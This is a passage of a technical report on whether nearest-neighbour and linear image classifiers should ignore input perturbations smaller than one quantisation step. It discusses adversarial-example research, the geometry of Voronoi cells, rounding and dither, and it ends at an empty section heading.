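# Adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers on quantised, limited-precision inputs

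## Background: quantised images, nearest neighbours and adversarial perturbations

A classifier assigns a label to an input, for instance the name of a digit to a picture of handwriting. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay the same under small input changes chosen to alter them. A digital image format stores each brightness value as one of a fixed number of levels, usually 256, so it cannot record changes below a certain size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known argument that a classifier should ignore changes too small for its input format to record. Do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar examples in a stored collection, ignore such changes? They are a good test of the argument because their behaviour follows from simple geometry, and a reader can work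 out much of it on paper.

### From light to grey levels

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras, describes how a camera converts light into numbers. During the exposure, photons hit a pixel and free electrons. A capacitor converts their charge into a voltage, an amplifier increases it, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the result into a whole number, the grey value. This last step is quantisation, which maps every voltage within a narrow range to the same grey value. With k bits per pixel, the grey values run from 0 to 2^k − 1, so 8 bits give 256 levels, from 0 to 255.

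The quantisation step is the gap between neighbouring storable values, here 1 grey level. An image is storable if all its values are permitted levels. Two different storable images therefore differ by at least one level somewhere. A sub-step perturbation changes each value by less than one level, and any nonzero sub-step perturbation of a storable image makes it unstorable. A classifier can still receive and respond to such an image, which no 8-bit file could contain, because software commonly converts pixels to floating-point numbers before classifying them.

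Two common ways to convert a continuous value to a level are rounding to nearest and truncation. Rounding sends 100.3 to 100 and 100.7 to 101, and its error never exceeds half a level. Truncation drops the fraction and sends both values to 100, so its error is always downwards and can approach a full level. If the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, the rounding error e is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and its variance is the integral of e² over that interval, which is 1/12 of a squared level. EMVA's noise model uses this variance for the converter. The typical rounding error is its square root, about 0.29 of a level. Truncation error has the same spread around an average of half a level.

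Many programs divide grey values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. One step is then 1/255, or about 0.0039. The divisor is 255 because 256 levels have 255 gaps between them. libpng's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2* uses the same convention, with black at 0 and the largest value at a given bit depth equal to 2^depth − 1.

One step can represent more light at one end of the scale than at the other, because PNG values need not be proportional to light intensity. The third edition of the PNG specification, from the web standards body W3C, allows 1 to 16 bits per sample, but not every depth in that range. In an example from libpng, a program must scale 5-bit data up to the next supported depth. A 16-bit step is 1/65,535 of the full range, 257 times finer than an 8-bit step, so a change well below one step in an 8-bit file can span a hundred steps in a 16-bit file.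 Models also differ in the numerical scale of their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues put the smallest bit of an 8-bit image at 0.007 for GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network whose inputs evidently cover a wider range than 0 to 1.

Much of the research uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers from 0 to 255. The source images were black and white, and an algorithm introduced the greys when it resized the digits and smoothed their edges. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 values.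 Below, "feature" means one such value, so a CIFAR-10 image has three features per pixel.

This report is about quantised inputs. In machine learning, "quantisation" more often means storing a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the classifier but not its inputs.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier gives an input the label of its closest training example. A k-NN classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines both by a database of labelled points and the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Training consists only of storing the examples.

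Two-pixel images are enough to show the method. Suppose the database contains four of them, two labelled "circle" and two labelled "cross", and the query is the image (101, 103). We can compare squared distances instead of distances, because they give the same order and don't require square roots.

| Training example | Label | Squared distance from (101, 103) |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | circle | 1² + 3² = 10 |
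| (106, 108) | cross | 5² + 5² = 50 |
| (108, 98) | cross | 7² + 5² = 74 |
| (90, 110) | circle | 11² + 7² = 170 |

The closest example is a circle, so 1-NN predicts "circle". Of the three closest examples, one is a circle and two are crosses, so 3-NN predicts "cross". With two classes, an odd k prevents tied votes.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy on real images depends on whether distance between pixel values tracks the label. For k-NN on unprocessed MNIST digits, LeCun and colleagues list test error rates of 5.0% in one experiment and 3.09% in another. Photographs are harder to classify. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dog against frog, and 1-NN classified 75% of test images correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

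To see where 1-NN changes its answer, move the query around. A point (a, b) is equally far from the circle at (100, 100) and the cross at (106, 108) when

(a − 100)² + (b − 100)² = (a − 106)² + (b − 108)².

The terms a² and b² cancel, leaving 3a + 4b = 725, a straight line that separates the points closer to the circle from those closer to the cross. The same cancellation happens for any pair of examples in any number of dimensions, where the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface that bisects the segment between the two examples at a right angle. The points closer to one example than to any other lie on that example's side of all its hyperplanes. They form a convex region with flat walls, called the example's Voronoi cell. Each distinct training example has one cell, and together the cells fill the input space.

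The nearest example is the same throughout a cell, so the 1-NN label is too. The label can change only at a wall between cells with different labels. It stays the same across the wall between the two crosses, for example, because both cells have the same label. A 1-NN classifier is therefore a step function. For k-NN, the regions are those in which the set of k nearest examples stays the same, and their walls are again pieces of the hyperplanes between pairs of examples.

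Nobody can compute this map in full for images. Wang and colleagues reported that computing it takes on the order of n log n + n^(d/2) operations for n examples in d dimensions (rounding d/2 up), and for MNIST the exponent is 392. They also proved that one can find the nearest point with a different 1-NN label in polynomial time without the map. One can therefore calculate the exact distance to a change of label for 1-NN on real images, which is rarely possible for neural networks.

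### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a vector of changes, one per feature, added to an input. It is adversarial if it makes the classifier give a wrong label. Judging whether a perturbation is small requires a norm, which gives the vector's size as a single number. The literature mostly uses three norms.

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
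- The L∞ norm is the largest single change.

If one pixel rises by 3 levels and another falls by 4, the L1 norm is 7, the L2 norm 5 and the L∞ norm 4. The norms can differ much more in high dimensions. A change of exactly 1 level in all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image has an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of √3,072, or about 55.4, and an L1 norm of 3,072. A sub-step perturbation is defined as one with an L∞ norm below 1 level, so its L2 norm can approach 55.4 levels on CIFAR-10 and √784 = 28 levels on MNIST.

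The norm that measures the perturbation can differ from the one the classifier uses to find neighbours. Hagai and Weiss, for example, always pick the nearest neighbour by L2 distance, but test against both L2-bounded and L∞-bounded perturbations. The difference matters here because limited precision constrains each feature separately, while the classifier uses a distance summed over all features.

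The flipping radius of a classifier at an input is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the label the classifier assigns, whether or not that label is correct. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) calls it the robustness radius. Strictly, the radius is a limit, because a perturbation of exactly that size may only reach the decision boundary, where two examples are equally near, and the label changes once the perturbation goes past it.

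The size of the perturbation needed to change the two-pixel query's label depends on the norm. At (101, 103), 3a + 4b is 715, which is 10 less than its value of 725 on the decision boundary.

- In L∞, a budget of r lets both pixels rise by r, which adds 7r to the sum. The wall is 10/7, or about 1.43 levels, away.
- In L2, the shortest route runs at a right angle to the wall. Each level of movement adds √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the radius is 2 levels.
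- In L1, it pays to spend the whole budget on the second pixel, which counts four times in the sum. The radius is 10/4 = 2.5 levels.

The wall towards the other cross is farther away in all three norms, so these are the true radii. Since 1.43 is greater than 1, no sub-step perturbation changes this query's 1-NN label.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test examples that a classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation in an allowed set. This set typically contains all perturbations up to a given size, called the budget. Hagai and Weiss give an example with four points and a straight boundary. All four points are on the correct side, so ordinary accuracy is 100%, but the boundary cuts through the circle of allowed perturbations around one of them,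 which reduces robust accuracy to 75%.

Exact robust accuracy is usually impractical to compute for neural networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Benchmarks instead run strong attacks and count the examples that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause errors on some of those examples.

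The budgets are easier to compare in grey levels. RobustBench uses the first three budgets below, including one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hagai and Weiss used the last.

| Budget | On the scale from 0 to 1 | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 |

The L2 budget comes to only 2.3 levels per feature when spread evenly over 3,072 features, although the total looks large. The MNIST budget is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend changes of about that size because an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits.

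The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is still 8 levels. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models that RobustBench had tested at that size. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. A sub-step perturbation is less than an eighth as large in the same norm, so any image that truly keeps its label under all changes of up to 8 levels also keeps it under every sub-step perturbation. If an image fails at 8 levels, the benchmark does not show how small a change would flip its label, which could be seven levels or half of one.

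## The argument that a classifier should ignore changes below its input's precision

The argument takes up only a few lines in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, they write, and so "discard all information below 1/255 of the dynamic range". From this they conclude that it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs if every feature differs by less than the precision. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

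1. Input features have limited precision, and the sensor or file format discards differences smaller than that precision.
2. A difference that the apparatus discards carries no information about the class.
3. A rational classifier does not change its answer because of a difference that carries no information about the class.

A classifier should therefore give the same label before and after any perturbation smaller than one step (the insensitivity requirement). The paper states the limit on precision and the conclusion but leaves the reasoning between them implicit. The premise about information is the most open to doubt, because two brightnesses a fifth of a level apart can round to different stored values.

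In their next sentence, Goodfellow and colleagues restrict the claim to problems with "well-separated classes". For these, they expect the classifier to give x and x + η the same class if the L∞ norm of η is below ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the storage to discard. Classes are separated if any two examples with different labels lie at least some fixed distance apart. They do not say how large this distance must be, but the claim needs some such condition because a classifier with more than one label has to change its label somewhere.

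The careful version of the argument also leaves the value of ε open. For an ordinary 8-bit image, ε is one level, but it can be larger than one step of the file format. If a program scales 5-bit data up to 8 bits, the file can hold 256 levels but the data uses only 32 of them, about 8.2 levels apart. By the same reasoning, the classifier should then ignore changes of several levels.

### Why a linear model breaks the requirement

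Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen perturbations make neural networks misclassify images. They suggested that the networks' extreme nonlinearity creates pockets of wrong labels, scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. To argue this, they needed a set of changes that any good classifier should ignore, however it works inside. They chose changes smaller than the input's precision, and because precision limits each feature separately, they measured the changes with the L∞ norm.

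A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and chooses the label by the sign of the total, called the score. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the score by the dot product w·η, where w is the list of weights. If no feature may move by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w), which moves every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each feature then shifts the score in the same direction by ε times the size of its weight. With n features and a mean weight size of m, the total shift is ε·m·n, which grows with n even though the limit on each feature stays the same.

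A hypothetical linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10's size has 3,072 weights, each +0.001 or −0.001 per grey level. It gives one image a score of 1.5, which logistic regression would convert to a probability of 82%. Moving one feature by half a level changes the score by only 0.0005, but moving every feature by half a level in the harmful direction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.001 × 3,072 = 1.536, to −0.036. The label flips although no feature has moved by a full level, so the classifier violates the insensitivity requirement.

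The same calculation gives a rule for any linear classifier. If the weights are expressed per grey level, changing each input value by less than one grey level can shift the score by any amount less than the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier therefore meets the requirement at an input exactly when the absolute score is at least that sum. Here the sum is 3.072 and the score is only 1.5, so the classifier does not meet it.

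Random changes of the same size hardly change the score. If each feature moves half a level up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change in score is 0.5 × 0.001 × √3,072, or about 0.028, which is 55 times smaller than the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, for the same reason, adding random noise within the ε limit to training images does little to make a network insensitive below its precision, because the noise rarely points in a harmful direction. They tested this on MNIST with a much larger ε of 0.25. A network that had misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images still misclassified 86.2% after training with noise of exactly ±ε on each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. A larger network of the same kind, trained on adversarial images instead, misclassified 17.9%. A classifier can thus ignore nearly every sub-step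 perturbation and still fail the requirement that it ignore all of them.

A neural network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, which measures how fast the training loss changes with each feature. Their fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and needs only one gradient calculation. They took its success against many networks as evidence that the networks are close to linear.

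### The panda and the digits

The best-known example in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet classifies differently after a perturbation with ε = 0.007, which is one grey level on GoogLeNet's input scale. The method moves each feature by the full ε, and therefore by one whole level, whereas the requirement covers only smaller changes. An 8-bit file can store the perturbed image, except where a value would fall below 0 or rise above 255. The example therefore shows that a network's classification can change when each feature moves by the smallest amount the format can record. A slightly smaller perturbation might also have worked, but the paper does not report the smallest one that did.

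On MNIST the changes are far larger. With ε = 0.25, or about 64 levels, the method raised a linear classifier's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues justify this size by saying that the content of MNIST images is "essentially binary", and they expect a classifier to cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. This reason to expect robustness depends on the content of the images, since storage precision would justify ignoring only changes below 0.0039. It does not apply to photographs, where intermediate greys matter.

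The radial basis function (RBF) network in the MNIST experiments resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier because it gives a high score only to inputs close to a stored centre. At ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier of all ten digits. The RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes and 60.6% on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the difference between the classifiers to the fact that a linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, while an RBF unit responds only near a specific point. In a separate comparison with deep networks, they note that a shallow linear model cannot have a constant output near each training point and also give different training points different outputs. A 1-NN classifier can do both, since its label is constant throughout each Voronoi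 cell. The protection this gives an input depends on its distance from the nearest boundary between cells with different labels.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made two objections to the reasoning. One is that the L∞ norm is a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". To a person, changing one corner pixel by ε is a much smaller alteration than changing every pixel by ε, yet both have the same L∞ norm. They used the L2 norm in their own experiments. This objection is good if the norm is meant to measure what people can see. It is weaker against the argument from precision, because storage rounds each feature separately, regardless of how many others change.

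Their other objection is about the growth with n. The shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of features, but so does the score itself, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Suppose the made-up classifier's image is enlarged from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels by copying each pixel into a block of four. If each copy has the same weight and the score has no constant term, changing every feature by half a level now shifts the score by 6.144 instead of 1.536. But the score has also risen from 1.5 to 6, so half a level per feature is still just enough to flip the label. Whether a small change can flip the label therefore depends on the size of the score relative to the weights. For the L2 norm, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the matching condition that small adversarial perturbations are possible when the score is much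 smaller than the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

Tanay and Griffin checked this on MNIST's 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little random noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the image width gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, which is nearly the same even though the large images have 51 times as many features. A change of that size is about 40 grey levels, so these classifiers are far from violating the insensitivity requirement on a typical digit.

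They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To cross the boundary, the 5,000 pixels on the right must move, on average, halfway to the opposite colour, so the flipping radius in L∞ is about 127 levels. At that point the right half is mid-grey, and a person would not know which class to choose either. The classifier far exceeds the requirement even though it is linear and has 10,000 features.

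Their rival explanation is that adversarial examples appear when the boundary lies close to the data. Start with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an input the label of the closer class average. It is a 1-NN classifier with one stored example per class, and its boundary bisects the line between the two averages at a right angle. Now tilt the boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary. Almost all images stay on the same side, so accuracy barely changes, but the boundary ends up much closer to them. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, put this in a formula for two classes with equally many examples. The average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

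½ · (distance between the class averages) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle of tilt. The number of features does not appear in it.

Training tilts the boundary when it fits a few awkward examples too closely. On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages such overfitting. Weakening it raised the tilt from about 5% of a right angle to 92%, which by their formula cuts the average distance to the boundary to about an eighth. They produced a more extreme case by first rescaling the data so that every direction had equal variance. This magnified tiny numerical errors in directions where the digits do not vary, and the SVM relied on those errors. Its error rate on test digits was still only 1.5%, but a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to produce an adversarial example. The SVM that needed a change of 4.6 was also linear and used the same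 digits and number of features, so linearity and dimension cannot explain the difference.

### Later tests

Later work separated the linear explanation's claim that vulnerability grows with the number of features from its claim that networks are close to linear where it matters.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the shift grows with the number of inputs, but more slowly than the formula ε·m·n suggests. Engineers usually set a network's weights at random before training, and make them smaller when there are more inputs so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift ε·m·n grows only as √n. The score's typical size stays constant, because with random weights its terms mostly cancel. For Tanay and Griffin's enlarged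 digits, by contrast, the weights formed a smooth pattern that matched the digits, so the score and the shift grew together.

These proofs apply to untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, enlarged from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Vulnerability still increased with image size, while accuracy did not depend on it. Their attacks changed each feature by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a grey level. These changes were smaller than one quantisation step, so the networks violated the requirement, and did so more often on larger images. Training on adversarial examples weakened the effect of size. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

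Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so it should not make classification harder. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version of this for MNIST. If every classifier is vulnerable to L2 perturbations of some size on the original digits, then every classifier is vulnerable to perturbations b times as large on digits enlarged b times in width, and the converse also holds. The unavoidable vulnerability per pixel therefore stays the same. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to weak training. When networks were trained on adversarial examples, each doubling of the width doubled the perturbation they could withstand, consistent with the theorem.

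Real high-resolution photographs do contain extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large images to four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the mean squared change per feature needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on a set of food photographs and more than 20 on a set of AI-generated pictures.

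Taking the square roots of their food results converts them to grey levels. For an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, the typical change per feature fell from 0.94 of a level at 64 pixels to 0.33 at 400. With adversarial training, it fell from 4.5 levels to 1.9. Even when the typical change is a third of a level, a few features may have moved by more than one level, so the perturbation is not necessarily sub-step. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the way networks are built.

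The evidence on linearity is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions with a different linear function in each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses from one region to another. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the strict form of the linear explanation implies that both images lie in the same region. The gradient along the line differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a linear approximation made at that image was inaccurate for the rest of the line. In networks trained to be robust, the line crossed up to five times fewer regions. These networks were therefore more linear than ordinary ones, although the linear explanation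 suggests they would be less linear.

Attacks that recalculate the gradient along the way are stronger than those that take a single gradient step, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites as further evidence against the linear explanation. If a network were linear within the allowed range, one step would give the worst perturbation, and recalculating the gradient would not help.

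However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradient very closely predicted its vulnerability to attacks of about 1.3 grey levels. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing nonlinear steps from a network's later layers yields adversarial images that fool other networks more often. These findings are compatible with those of Sotoudeh and Thakur, since a gradient can show which networks are more vulnerable on average and still describe individual lines badly. Near-linear behaviour is probably only part of the cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They favour an explanation in which networks pack more features into their internal signals than those signals have dimensions to keep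 apart.

### The requirement without the explanation

The insensitivity requirement does not depend on the linear explanation of why classifiers violate it, because none of the three premises behind the requirement involves weights, gradients or the number of features. If the linear explanation is wrong, the networks that changed their labels over a fifth of a grey level still violated the requirement, for some other reason. Rejecting the explanation would mean giving up the expectation that any near-linear classifier with enough features must violate the requirement, but Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images already contradict that expectation.

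The requirement can therefore also apply to classifiers that the linear explanation was not meant to cover, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no trained weights. Its justification then depends entirely on the premises, especially the claim that a difference too small to store carries no information about the class.

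## What rounding discards, and whether sub-step differences carry information

Rounding to the nearest level divides the brightness scale into cells one level wide, such as the one from 100.5 to 101.5, and discards a value's position inside its cell. An 8-bit camera that rounds this way stores both 100.51 and 101.49 as 101, so a difference of 0.98 disappears. But it stores 100.49 as 100 and 100.51 as 101, which turns a difference of 0.02 into a whole level. The premise that an 8-bit format discards every difference below one level is therefore false if taken literally.

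A small change survives rounding if it moves a value across the edge of a cell. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, a rise of δ levels, with δ below 1, has probability δ of moving it into the next cell. Brightening a scene by 0.3 of a level therefore leaves about 70% of the stored values unchanged and raises about 30% by a full level. Over a whole image, even a change much smaller than a level will usually alter at least one stored value. If all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10-sized image rise by a thousandth of a level, and their positions within their cells are independent, the chance that no stored value changes is 0.999^3,072, or about 5%.

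Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* that small changes can overflow into the highest bits of a stored value. For example, a rise of a fifth of a level, from 127.4 to 127.6, changes the rounded value from 127 (01111111 in binary) to 128 (10000000), which flips all eight bits.

### Half a step is safe, a full step is not

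Storable images are a special case, because rounding restores them exactly whenever every change to a feature is below half a level. Each value in a storable image is a whole number at the centre of its rounding cell, half a level from either edge, so a smaller change cannot move it out of the cell. Rounding treats each feature separately, so this holds however many features change.

This guarantee fails for changes between half a step and a full step. A change of +0.7 moves 100 to 100.7, which rounds to 101. One such change makes the rounded image differ from the original, unless it pushes the value past the end of the scale. At exactly half a step, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties.

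Rounding can remove a perturbation in this range or enlarge it. The made-up linear classifier of the previous section had 3,072 weights of ±0.001 per level and a score of 1.5. Moving every feature by 0.49 of a level in the harmful direction lowers the score to about −0.005 and flips the label, but rounding the image before classifying it undoes the change completely. Moving every feature by 0.6 of a level lowers the score to −0.34, and rounding then turns each 0.6 into a full level, which lowers the score to −1.57.

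When a storable image is perturbed, truncation removes any increase of less than a full level (100.99 becomes 100), but any decrease, however small, changes the stored value (99.999 becomes 99). A value of 0 is again an exception, because it cannot go lower. A program can avoid this asymmetry by adding half a level before it truncates, which is equivalent to rounding to nearest. Addepalli and colleagues make a similar correction when they reduce images to fewer levels. After cutting off the low bits, they shift every value up by half a cell so that the errors fall on both sides of zero.

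### Three places where a small change can enter

A sub-step change can occur in the scene, before the sensor measures it. For example, a slightly brighter lamp changes the voltage in each pixel, which the converter then rounds. The original voltages can lie anywhere in their cells, so the half-step guarantee does not apply. The images stored before and after the change may be identical or may differ by a whole level at many pixels. If the insensitivity requirement is applied to the scene, the camera and classifier together must give the same label before and after the change, so the classifier has to ignore some full-level differences between files.

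A change can also enter after storage, if someone adds 0.2 to one of the floating-point numbers that the classifier receives. Unless the program then rounds that number, the classifier itself must give the storable image and its fractional neighbour the same label.

The file cannot store a change smaller than one quantisation step, so every classifier meets the requirement, even one that changes its label whenever a single pixel moves by one level.

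In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio similarly distinguished attackers who feed data directly to a model from attackers who can only alter what a camera sees. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the photographs to an image classifier. A large fraction still fooled it. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 levels, so the experiment does not test sub-step changes, but it shows that a carefully chosen pattern can survive being photographed.

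Some fractional inputs are computed from whole-number pixel values in the file. If a program shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, a block of 100, 100, 100 and 101 becomes 100.25. Changing another pixel in the block to 101 raises the average to 100.5. This quarter-level difference reflects a full-level change in a stored pixel, so a classifier may have good reason to use it. The sensible step size for such an input is a quarter of a level, because no change to the stored pixels can produce a smaller difference.

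### How noise preserves small differences

Noise can make a sub-step change in the scene detectable across many pixels even when no single pixel reveals it. Without noise, a blank wall with a brightness of 100.1 gives 100 at every pixel, and brightening it to 100.4 still gives 100 at every pixel. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (Rapp, Dawson and Goyal, 2018) describes the same problem for repeated measurements. If the noise is much smaller than a step, the rounded samples are usually identical, and their average is no more informative than any one of them.

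If random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 is added before rounding, the average stored value equals the true value. With a true value of 100.3, for example, the sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between 99.8 and 100.8. It exceeds 100.5 and rounds to 101 in 30% of cases, and it rounds to 100 in the other 70%. The average stored value is therefore 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 101 = 100.3. The same argument works for any fraction. Xu and Jacques (2018), in *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices*, prove the matching result for truncation, with noise spread between 0 and 1.

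Engineers call such noise dither. In *Quantization and Dither*, Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992) credit Roberts with its first use in a form called subtractive dither, on pictures in the early 1960s. Roberts added uniform noise one step wide to a video signal, quantised the sum, and then subtracted the same noise, which left an error independent of the signal. Without the subtraction, the average error is still zero, but its spread depends on the signal. When the signal is a fraction f of a step above a level, the stored value has a variance of f(1 − f), which is zero at the level and 1/4 halfway to the next.

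In informal listening tests, Lipshitz and colleagues reduced sound from 16 bits to 8. Without dither, the distortion was plainly audible. Adding uniform dither without subtracting it afterwards removed the distortion but left noise whose loudness varied with the signal.

Imaging researchers also use dither. *Binary sampling ghost imaging* (2017) describes experiments that reconstruct a picture from correlations between many light measurements, each reduced to one bit. It reports the best results with dither of between half a step and one step, and much worse images without it. *Optimal Compression of Floating-point Astronomical Images Without Significant Loss of Information* (2010) describes a compression method for telescope images that adds dither before rounding and subtracts it afterwards, and notes that moderate noise helps to detect faint signals in quantised data.

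Cameras often need no added dither. In EMVA's model, photon noise and electronic noise both enter before the converter. This noise is closer to Gaussian than to uniform, so the average stored value is slightly off. The rounding error is a sawtooth that repeats every level, and Gaussian noise smooths it out. Once the noise has a standard deviation σ of at least a third of a level, the largest remaining error in the average is about exp(−2π²σ²)/π, which is 0.036 of a level at σ = 1/3 and 0.002 at σ = 1/2. Rapp and colleagues found that adding subtractive dither stops helping at roughly σ = 1/3, because the natural noise is then sufficient.

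### Detecting a shift of 0.3 of a level

Take a grey image of 64 by 48 pixels, 3,072 in all, and brighten the whole scene by 0.3 of a level. Assume uniform noise one level wide, independent from pixel to pixel. Each stored value is then one of two neighbouring levels, so its standard deviation is at most half a level. The standard error of the mean, which is the typical random error in the image's average brightness, is at most

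0.5 / √3,072 ≈ 0.009 levels.

The average stored value rises by 0.3, which is 33 times this error. If the original brightness has to be estimated from another noisy photograph, the error of the difference is at most 0.013, and the increase is still 23 times as large. The increase is too large to be due to chance, even though every pixel in the scene changed by less than one step.

More noise makes the shift harder to detect. For Gaussian noise, the variance of a stored value is close to σ² + 1/12, which gives the following errors for the same image:

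| Noise before rounding | Standard error of the mean | Shift of 0.3 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one level wide | at most 0.009 | at least 33 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 level | 0.010 | 29 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 level | 0.019 | 16 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 levels | 0.090 | 3.3 |

The calculation also assumes independent noise. EMVA's standard makes the same assumption and states that common processing steps break it, including denoising, sharpening and debayering (filling in each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours). If the errors moved together in blocks of 16 pixels, the image would have only 192 independent blocks. The standard error would then rise to at most 0.036, and the shift would still be eight times as large. Denoising before the final rounding is a more serious problem, since it can remove the noise that acts as dither. The shift may then vanish on a blank wall. In a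 textured scene it would still push about 30% of the pixels over a rounding edge, and a comparison with the earlier photograph would reveal it.

The change can also be uneven. If half the pixels rise by 0.3 and the other half fall by 0.3 in a known pattern, one can reverse the sign of the second half and average as before. Xu and Jacques use the more general fact that, with dither, rounding errors largely cancel when one adds many of them with fixed weights.

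A linear classifier computes such a weighted sum, so a camera gives it little protection. Suppose the made-up classifier has a score of 1.5 on the true brightness values, and someone changes the scene by half a level per feature in the harmful direction. With uniform dither, the average score after rounding is −0.036, the same as without rounding. Noise gives the scores a standard deviation of at most 0.028, so the label flips in at least nine photographs out of ten. Controlling the light this finely at every pixel would be very hard in practice, and Kurakin and colleagues note that attackers in the physical world cannot rely on doing so. If an attacker did manage it, the 8-bit format would not stop the attack.

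### Faint signals that bear on the class

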